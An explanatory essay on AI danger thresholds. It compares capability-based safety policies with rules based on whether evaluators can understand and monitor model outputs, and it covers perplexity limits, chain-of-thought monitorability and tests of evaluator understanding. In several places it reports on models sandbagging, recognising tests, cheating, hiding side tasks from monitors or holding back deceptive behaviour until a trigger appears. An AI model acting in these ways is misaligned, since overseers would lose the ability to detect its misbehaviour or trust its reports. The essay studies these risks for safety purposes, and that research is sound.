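# Setting AI Danger Thresholds by What Evaluators Can Understand

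## How are dangerous AI capabilities defined now, and what is the alternative?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies that set out in advance when a system becomes too dangerous for ordinary precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. These policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Developers rely heavily on task evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These tests score a model on whether it completes set tasks, such as breaking into a web browser or doing a piece of research.

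Several proposals now use a different rule, based on whether evaluators can understand and verify a system's outputs. Evaluators are the people who, alone or with tools, must decide whether an AI system's output is correct and safe to use. A system crosses the comprehension threshold when evaluators can no longer understand or verify its outputs well enough to make that decision. The two rules can produce opposite results for the same pair of models.

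### From a named harm to a safeguard

To set a capability threshold, a developer starts with a harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital network. It works out what a model would have to be able to do before that harm became much more likely, and defines the threshold as that ability. It then chooses tests relevant to the ability and sets safeguards that take effect when the results are worrying enough.

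OpenAI went through the whole sequence in 2026. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the company's two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at High needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, while a model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not anyone plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

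On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached this level. That was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and to set up monitors to read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts.

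OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently discovered flaws. Astra far outperformed the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two unreported flaws in the process. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August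 that the company was revising the framework, so the two conditions above are those OpenAI applied in September.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns a less direct harm. If AI systems could do the work of top research teams, progress in weapons or in AI might happen faster than anyone could respond. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if either the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81.

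Anthropic's safeguards include central logs of all critical AI development work and outside review of its published risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. It still listed version 3.4 of the policy as current on December 2, 2026.

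Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, it added one for harmful manipulation. AI News' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains* describes this level as covering models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in high-stakes contexts". Google DeepMind (2025) runs early-warning evaluations and applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. The latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 from April 2026, added another marker, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas of risk.

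### What the tests can settle

A great strength of task evaluations is that their results are clear. An attack on a browser either works or it doesn't, so OpenAI could give the same 20 flaws to Astra and to GPT-5.6 Sol and compare the results. Another team with access to the models and the test could repeat the comparison. Because the test is based on a specific harm, a bad result also helps identify the safeguards needed. A model that writes working attacks needs filters on cyber requests and tighter control over who can use it, while a model that helps people make pathogens needs different filters.

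Completing a task proves that a model can do it, but a model may fail only because the testers prompted it badly. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make many attempts and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

Even careful testers hit this limit. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities without writing harder tasks. METR did judge that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects of several weeks. It based this judgment on the task scores, the trend across earlier models, some information from Anthropic,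 and its own observation that the model made poor choices about which results mattered in an open-ended task.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says it is still developing threat models and tests for this. When METR examined GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and concluded that this was unlikely, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The search also found many cases of cheating. This method works only as long as the reasoning is legible and reflects what the model is doing, so judging the model's capability already depends on judging how well evaluators understand it. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests as tests more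 often than the company believes.

Tests also become saturated, meaning that a model scores 100% and evaluators can no longer use the test to tell it from a stronger one. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated research are now saturated, and the company is less confident in its "low" risk rating in that area. Six months earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

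Disagreements over Anthropic's models in November 2026 showed how subjective danger thresholds are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, concluded from the public evidence that the company had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also objected to Anthropic's decision not to declare the threshold crossed. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives METR's estimate of the acceleration as about 1.9 times,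 possibly as much as 3.

Although this threshold includes a number, informed people still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. The wording leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without AI's help, which no one can observe directly, and the link to automation need only be plausible. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways.

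Other thresholds have no number. For Mythos 5.2's biology tests, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the next threshold, but asked what score would have crossed it. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If the developer has not set a pass mark beforehand, it can count almost any result as below the threshold, and no test can show that it is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticises the missing details of OpenAI's evaluations, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises Google DeepMind's reliance on internal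 judgement.

Developers can fix some of these problems by writing harder tests and publishing pass marks. But even with more tests, failing them would not prove that a model lacks a capability, and a model could still deliberately underperform. As developers run out of useful tests, the decision depends more on how people interpret ambiguous evidence, some of which AI systems helped produce.

### A threshold that depends on who is judging

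A comprehension threshold measures a relation between a system and its evaluators, much as whether a lorry is too heavy depends on the bridge as well as the lorry. A model that has crossed the threshold may fall back below it if the evaluators get better tools or another month. An unchanged model can also cross it if half the evaluators are dismissed.

Capability-based policies already contain traces of this idea. Under Anthropic's scheme, a developer can argue that its models are safe by showing that they cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, "which would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. Whether sabotage goes unnoticed depends on who is checking for it. Anthropic also expects that, around the automated research threshold, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind Anthropic's own risk assessments and might be able to tamper with the evidence. It treats these possibilities as reasons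 for stricter standards of proof, but it does not make loss of understanding a trigger in its own right.

To do so, a developer would have to decide what "understanding" means, and the word has at least four meanings. Suppose an AI agent rewrites part of a bank's payment program to make it faster. An engineer may be able to follow the new code, meaning she can read it and explain what each step does. She may be able to verify it without reading it, for instance by running the old and new versions on last year's payments and comparing the results. Either can happen without the other, since people can follow a plausible argument and miss an error in it, or confirm a correct answer that they couldn't explain.

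The engineer may understand the code without knowing why the agent wrote it. The agent might have removed a fraud check because the check was slow and no test covered it, or because it misread its instructions. The code would be identical in both cases, so she needs evidence about the agent, such as its chain of thought. She might predict the agent's next actions quite well from its record alone, as sailors could predict tides long before anyone could explain them. But such forecasts are least reliable when conditions change, for example when the agent gets access to live accounts.

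A threshold based on comprehension would need to require that the evaluator can explain an output, predict what changing it would do, and find its errors, not just follow its steps. Verification means establishing that the output is correct, with or without understanding why. If evaluators could confirm that a program worked but couldn't understand it, the program would trigger a rule that insists on comprehension, even if it only sorted a list, but not a rule that accepts verification. Neither rule covers the agent's reasons or its next action, which are what a developer worried about sabotage most needs to know.

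The comprehension gap is the difference between how much an evaluator understands and how much they need to understand to make a particular judgement. The gap can be zero even for an evaluator who knows very little, if the stakes are low and a simple check is enough.

### Why a better model can leave more errors

An invented example shows how much the two approaches can differ. Model A is right 90% of the time, and evaluators catch 95% of its errors. Model B is right 97% of the time, but its errors are harder to spot, and evaluators catch only 20%. For 1,000 outputs from each model, the figures are as follows:

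| Invented figures, per 1,000 outputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 900 | 970 |
| Errors | 100 | 30 |
| Errors that evaluators catch | 95 | 6 |
| Undetected errors | 5 | 24 |
| Undetected errors, as a share of all outputs | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The last row is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that evaluators miss: 0.10 × 0.05 for Model A and 0.03 × 0.80 for Model B. B does better on a task evaluation, but it leaves nearly five times as many undetected errors. This is because evaluators miss 16 times the share of errors that they miss with A, although B's error rate is less than a third of A's. If nobody checked the models' work, B would be the safer choice, with 30 errors against 100. Evaluators would have to catch about 83% of B's errors for it to leave as few undetected errors as A.

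B can be acceptable despite its high performance if evaluators detect enough of its errors, but an accuracy score alone does not measure how many they detect. The detection rate is harder to obtain because someone has to know the total number of errors, including those the evaluators missed. The totals also leave out severity. Twenty-four misspelt street names would matter less than one wrong drug dose, so anyone who sets a limit on undetected errors still has to name the harm that the limit is meant to prevent.

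## Who wants thresholds based on human understanding, and what do they ask for?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that evaluators should examine how well a developer understands its model, as well as how the model behaves. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on a limit to development and stay below it until people can monitor AI systems well enough to go further. Google DeepMind's levels for deceptive reasoning and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already rely partly on human understanding.

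Proposals differ considerably in what people must understand. Hubinger wanted a developer to know why its model behaves as it does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind focus more on whether people would notice a model misbehaving, while Article 14 mostly concerns knowing what a system can and cannot do.

### Testing the developer as well as the model

Hubinger accepted behavioural tests as a way to find out whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. A developer can train the model on the dangerous task and see how well it does. If the training works by trial and reward, the model could hide its ability by never attempting the behaviour that earns the reward. Hubinger thought training on worked examples would be much harder for a model to resist.

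Testing whether a model would try is harder, because a deceptive model only has to behave well during tests. Hubinger used an example from Paul Christiano, another safety researcher. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Nobody has published the primes, but anyone who saw them could check them with a single multiplication. A model could behave perfectly until it saw those primes. No evaluator could include them in a test, so the model would pass every test and might misbehave years later.

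One commenter doubted that recognising a test is always easier than staging one. It doesn't always have to be easier, because a model can recognise a test from a single reliable signal. The worry that models will recognise tests has also become more practical since 2023, because Anthropic has admitted that its own models do.

Hubinger sketched a simplified rule under which developers could train their next model if it could not cause a catastrophe even by trying. If it might be able to, they would need good evidence that it wouldn't try, including proof that they understood their model, with stricter requirements as capability rose. Without that evidence, they would train nothing larger. Hubinger expected the public to find this reasonable, because other industries do not normally release powerful products they don't understand.

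He admitted that nobody knew how to prove such understanding. In a follow-up, he listed four kinds of evaluation and the assumption each depends on, but for evaluations of understanding he put three question marks in place of the assumption.

The nearest thing to a test was causal scrubbing, a method from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Researchers say which parts of a model produce a behaviour, then scramble the activity in the other parts. If the behaviour survives, their explanation passes. Hubinger pointed out that "every part matters" would always pass because it leaves nothing to scramble, so someone who knew nothing about the model could pass. A commenter replied that Redwood was working on a partial fix, but agreed that it didn't answer all the concerns. Hubinger added that the method checks an explanation only on a chosen set of inputs, so it could miss the rare input on which a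 deceptive model acts.

Hubinger also discussed retraining a model without some of its data. A developer that knew where a behaviour came from should be able to predict what would change. A commenter objected that no institution could afford to train the largest models twice. Hubinger agreed that actually retraining them would be too expensive, but he thought someone could find a good approximation.

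Other commenters questioned whether understanding had to come first. One imagined a system in two parts, where one part does tasks and the other cuts the first part's computing power when a task looks risky. Evaluators could push the whole system towards catastrophic behaviour and see whether the second part still cut the power, without knowing how either part worked. Another argued that training a very powerful model on dangerous tasks might be unsafe if nobody had first checked the model's intentions. That is a problem for Hubinger's rule, which begins with capability tests. Hubinger replied that developers would need some independent reason to believe that the model could not interfere with its training.

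Hubinger's case against relying on behavioural tests is strong, but a regulator could not have enforced his alternative because it could not have distinguished a developer that understood its model from one that only had a plausible story about it.

### A limit that better monitoring could lift

OpenAI's proposal is easier to test. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability. Their reason, quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

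Because the limits are relative, they could loosen without any change to the models. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI would allow this as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how well people or other models can tell what a model is doing.

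Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had described more of the mechanism in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should share perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree on limits based on it and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, gives Pachocki's example of sufficient progress, which is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought.

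Under this plan, developers must stop when a model reaches a set performance score, and whether they may then continue depends on human understanding. A pure comprehension threshold would also stop a company whose monitors failed while its model was still well short of the perplexity limit. The plan would let that company carry on without breaking the agreement.

### Perplexity, and why Anthropic objects

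A language model learns to predict text during pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of its training. It works through the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually came next. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, their geometric mean. Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, so here it is 4. The model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If it had given each correct token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would have been 2.

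Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, down from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5.

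Perplexity can still improve, while models have already saturated some task evaluations. Using perplexity also means developers don't have to guess which dangerous abilities to test for, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear in the next range.

Comparing companies is harder, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. If another splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the whole word still has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but the perplexity per token is 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to a shared limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for it would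 not be hard. That seems right for tokens, but each company also tests on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict than other code.

A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and much of the recent progress has come from that stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models learned to reason at length during that time, and a perplexity limit would barely have detected this change.

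Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection with numbers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss had three drawbacks as a basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, sets several models' losses beside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

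| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which were both more capable by Anthropic's measure. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

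The other two drawbacks Kaplan names are ways companies might respond to a limit. They could change the number by training a model differently or reformatting the test. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that this shift "may be a more dangerous path".

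Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including general capability, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how well models can evade monitoring. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so the two companies are closer than the argument over perplexity suggests. But Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using perplexity alone. If developers added the ability to evade monitoring to the trigger, a failure of oversight could stop development directly, even before a model reached a given loss.

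### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. In practice, the monitor is often another AI model that reads an agent's actions and chain of thought and flags anything suspicious.

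A useful score has to count false alarms as well as missed misbehaviour. Suppose an agent sabotages its task in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. The monitor flags 90 of the sabotaged runs and 20 of the honest ones, so it catches 90% of the sabotage and clears 80% of the honest work. One simple score multiplies the two, giving 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every run would catch all the sabotage but clear none of the honest work, so it would score 1 × 0 = 0.

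OpenAI published a large set of such tests in December 2025. In some, researchers changed the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the change had affected the answer. Others tested whether the monitor could identify the model's method or detect a particular property of the finished work, such as a hidden flaw. Most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors did better with the chain of thought than with the actions alone, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

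METR reached a similarly hopeful result in August 2025. When a hint was so complicated that a model had to reason to use it, the model's written reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. In January 2026, METR described a prototype that gives an agent an ordinary task and a secret side task, then measures how often a monitor notices the side task and how well the agent can avoid detection.

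In all these tests the researchers know what the monitor should find, usually because they arranged it. They can't be sure a monitor would do as well against misbehaviour nobody planted, especially if the model was trying hard to hide it.

OpenAI's November 2026 study also used two indirect measures. One is how much a model can do without writing any reasoning. A monitor has a chance to read a plan for an attack if the model needs to write out its steps, but may see nothing if the model can plan silently. The other is how far a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. A model that could leave out a topic on request might also be able to leave out a plan to deceive someone. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, and neither shows how much misbehaviour a monitor misses.

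Even a perfect monitorability score would measure only part of how well people understand a model and its work. A model might write honest, readable reasoning and still produce a proof that no mathematician could follow or a drug design that no chemist could explain. OpenAI's first threshold would allow this model, because the threshold is mainly a rule about noticing misbehaviour and doesn't require that anyone can check the model's work.

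### Why monitorability is declining

Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought, which was a good sign for monitoring.

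By September, Pachocki expected monitoring to become less useful, and *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons. First, models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AI systems and use tools. Developers have to train many of those exchanges directly, but they try not to train the chain of thought, because a model penalised for bad thoughts may learn to hide them. As the exchanges and the chain of thought mix, they become harder to keep separate. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining makes models more capable even when they write out no reasoning.

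OpenAI's November study, which Pachocki co-wrote, supports the last two reasons. Models with lower perplexity or certain design changes could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

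These results make a perplexity limit look less arbitrary, because improving perplexity seems to weaken monitoring. draganover (2026) drew this connection in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asked every leading developer to publish its models' perplexity alongside the length of task they can do without writing out their reasoning. But reinforcement learning can also weaken monitoring, and a perplexity limit would not restrict it. OpenAI's own study helps Kaplan's case on this point.

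GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of the decline so far. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", based on its evaluations of the Astra class of models. He also judged Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to try to do the right thing. Both could be true, but weaker monitoring leaves less evidence for the claim about alignment.

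Part of the concern was about how OpenAI had built Astra. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, pointed to a report in The Information that OpenAI was using a new technique that would reveal less of a model's thinking. According to draganover, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before producing any text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called Astra's lack of monitorability alarming, though he thought the leak had briefly made the situation look even worse than it was.

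Evidence from outside the companies supports the same conclusion. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, described an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained to hide things from a monitor, and monitorability improved in every case. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been made harder to monitor. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a model's internal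 activity.

But rewarding a model for informative reasoning doesn't remove its ability to solve hard problems without writing anything, so it might write an honest account of most of its work and do the rest silently. If Pachocki is right about the trend, a threshold based on monitorability would become harder to meet with each generation of models. A developer that wanted to continue would have to improve its monitoring faster than its models became harder to monitor.

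### Two rules that already exist

Google DeepMind came close to a comprehension threshold before OpenAI did. In February 2025, it added two levels for instrumental reasoning to its safety framework. The concern is that a model could work out how to reach a goal by deceiving the people in charge of it. At Level 1, the model has enough situational awareness, and is good enough at getting around basic oversight, that without extra safeguards Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. At Level 2, Google DeepMind could not detect or rule out such undermining even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

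Level 2 depends on what evaluators can detect, so better monitors could move a model back to Level 1. But the evidence comes largely from task evaluations. In 2025, the company's researchers built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and no model they tried showed a worrying level of either. Such tests can show that a model is still too weak to evade oversight, but they are much less useful for judging how good the oversight is once a model is strong.

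At Level 1, Google DeepMind planned to have an automated monitor read the model's reasoning. It did not expect this to be enough for stronger models. For Level 2, where human understanding would matter most, its framework offered research instead of a settled safeguard.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems based on how people use them, regardless of how capable they are. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to judge who can repay a loan. The supplier must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The law also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

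This is a duty to make understanding possible, in proportion to the risk. It sets no minimum level of understanding below which the system must be taken out of use. It also doesn't require people to understand each output. A bank employee might know that a lending system is unreliable for people with short credit histories, and when to overrule it, without being able to explain why it rejected a particular applicant.

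The only number in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This rule sets no standard for how well they must check, so two people who trust the machine too much could both confirm the same mistake.

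### Who names a number, a tester and a consequence?

None of the four sets a minimum level of human understanding as a number. They also differ in who would do the testing and what would happen after a failure:

| Proposal or rule | Number | Tester | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2023 | None | None named | The developer trains no larger models |
| OpenAI, 2026 | None yet, though perplexity could supply one | None named | Developers wait until monitoring improves; no penalty for breaking the agreement |
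| Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels | None | Google DeepMind | Automated monitoring at Level 1; further research at Level 2 |
| Article 14 | Two people, for remote biometric identification | Mostly the supplier, with national authorities able to investigate | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Only Article 14 has the force of law, and it requires the least understanding. OpenAI's plan would do far more to slow AI development if companies followed it, but Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed their post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures and said what the first test should be about, but a company could endorse the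 plan today without having to change anything.

Pachocki had been more specific about enforcement in September, suggesting that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety requirements. Adding an auditor to OpenAI's plan would be fairly simple, but deciding what the auditor should accept as proof that monitoring was good enough would be harder. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. He would rather limit computing power or make companies wait before using new models, because neither rule requires a judgement about understanding. Hubinger ran into much the same difficulty in 2023.

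The evaluators' competence also gets little attention in these proposals, although Arcadia Impact has developed a method for assessing decision-makers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would track, among other things, how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic offers this measure to inform the public and governments, who would still have to decide how far oversight could decline before development had to stop.

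## How can an evaluator's understanding be measured?

A rule that stops a company when its evaluators no longer understand its models needs a test that evaluators can fail. A tester could ask evaluators to rate how well they understand an output, explain it, or predict what a change to it would do. The tester could also plant errors for them to find, or have them continue the work without their AI tools. The same person's results can differ greatly from one test to another.

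### From asking to testing

Asking evaluators how well they understand something is easy but unreliable, because people overrate their understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts a classic finding by Rozenblit and Keil that people feel they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks for a detailed explanation. AI help can improve people's work without making them better judges of it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fernandes and colleagues gave people logic problems like those in the US law school entrance test. With a language model's help, people scored about 3 points above the baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

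In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators who received AI suggestions usually reported understanding their task better than those who worked alone, but they failed basic checks of understanding about as often. A company that asked its reviewers whether they understood its models would mostly learn how confident the reviewers were.

Asking evaluators to explain an output exposes some of these gaps, but they may be repeating an explanation they read, possibly one the model wrote. *Irresponsible Counselors* also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people read clear explanations of how a model made decisions. They felt they understood the model, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

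Prediction is harder to fake. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested 80 university graduates on the reasoning two models wrote while solving simple school maths problems. Each of the 50 questions asked which of four marked sentences, if deleted, would change a sentence the model writes later. The researchers found the answers by deleting each sentence and rerunning the model.

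In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model wrote that each sprint was 60 metres. This statement depended on a sentence containing an instruction to go step by step, though most readers would probably pick the earlier sentence giving the distance. Participants chose the correct sentence 29% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. Education and experience with AI made no difference. Even when at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

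These people could easily have checked the sums, so they could verify the model's answer without being able to predict how it got there. The test also requires more understanding than most oversight does. A monitor looking for a plan to deceive someone needs only the gist of the reasoning, not what triggered each sentence. The result is therefore strong evidence against trusting one's own explanation of why a model wrote something, but weaker evidence against reading its chain of thought.

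A tester can plant errors in otherwise sound work and count how many the evaluator finds, as researchers have done with programmers. This measures how often the evaluator notices problems, which ordinary work rarely reveals. It can't cover kinds of error that the tester didn't think of.

The last option is to switch off the AI and ask the evaluator to extend the work, for example by adapting a program to a new case. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) explains why leaving the AI on can ruin such a test. The paper is about exams for workers, but the same problem arises when testing evaluators. If someone who can't do the task can paste it into an AI and send back the reply, the score partly measures the AI. The paper calls the success rate of this strategy the task's AI floor.

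Suppose the floor is 60%, and a candidate has a 50% chance of doing the human part of the task. When she fails, she falls back on the AI, which works 60% of the time, so her overall success rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. In Peh and colleagues' model, the floor multiplies the information the task provides about her by 1 minus the floor divided by her success rate, which is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. The tester would need four times as many tasks to measure her as precisely as with no floor. Careful design can help. When Peh and colleagues tested the grading of their own exam, only one of 155 people or programs that simply copied the AI's answer reached the passing standard.

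An evaluator who cannot extend a piece of work may still judge it well, as an editor can spot a plot hole in a novel she couldn't have written. Failing to extend the work is therefore weaker evidence of poor understanding than missing an error planted in it.

### A written record of what the decision-maker doesn't understand

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) combine most of these tests into the Arcadia Impact method, which applies them to the person who decides whether to deploy an AI system. The method starts from the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good safety case used to be a sign that its writers understood the system, but an AI can now produce a coherent one that no person understands.

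Under this method, the decision-maker has to understand four things:

- the safety justification, meaning the argument and evidence that the system is safe;
- the system in its context, including where it will operate;
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong;
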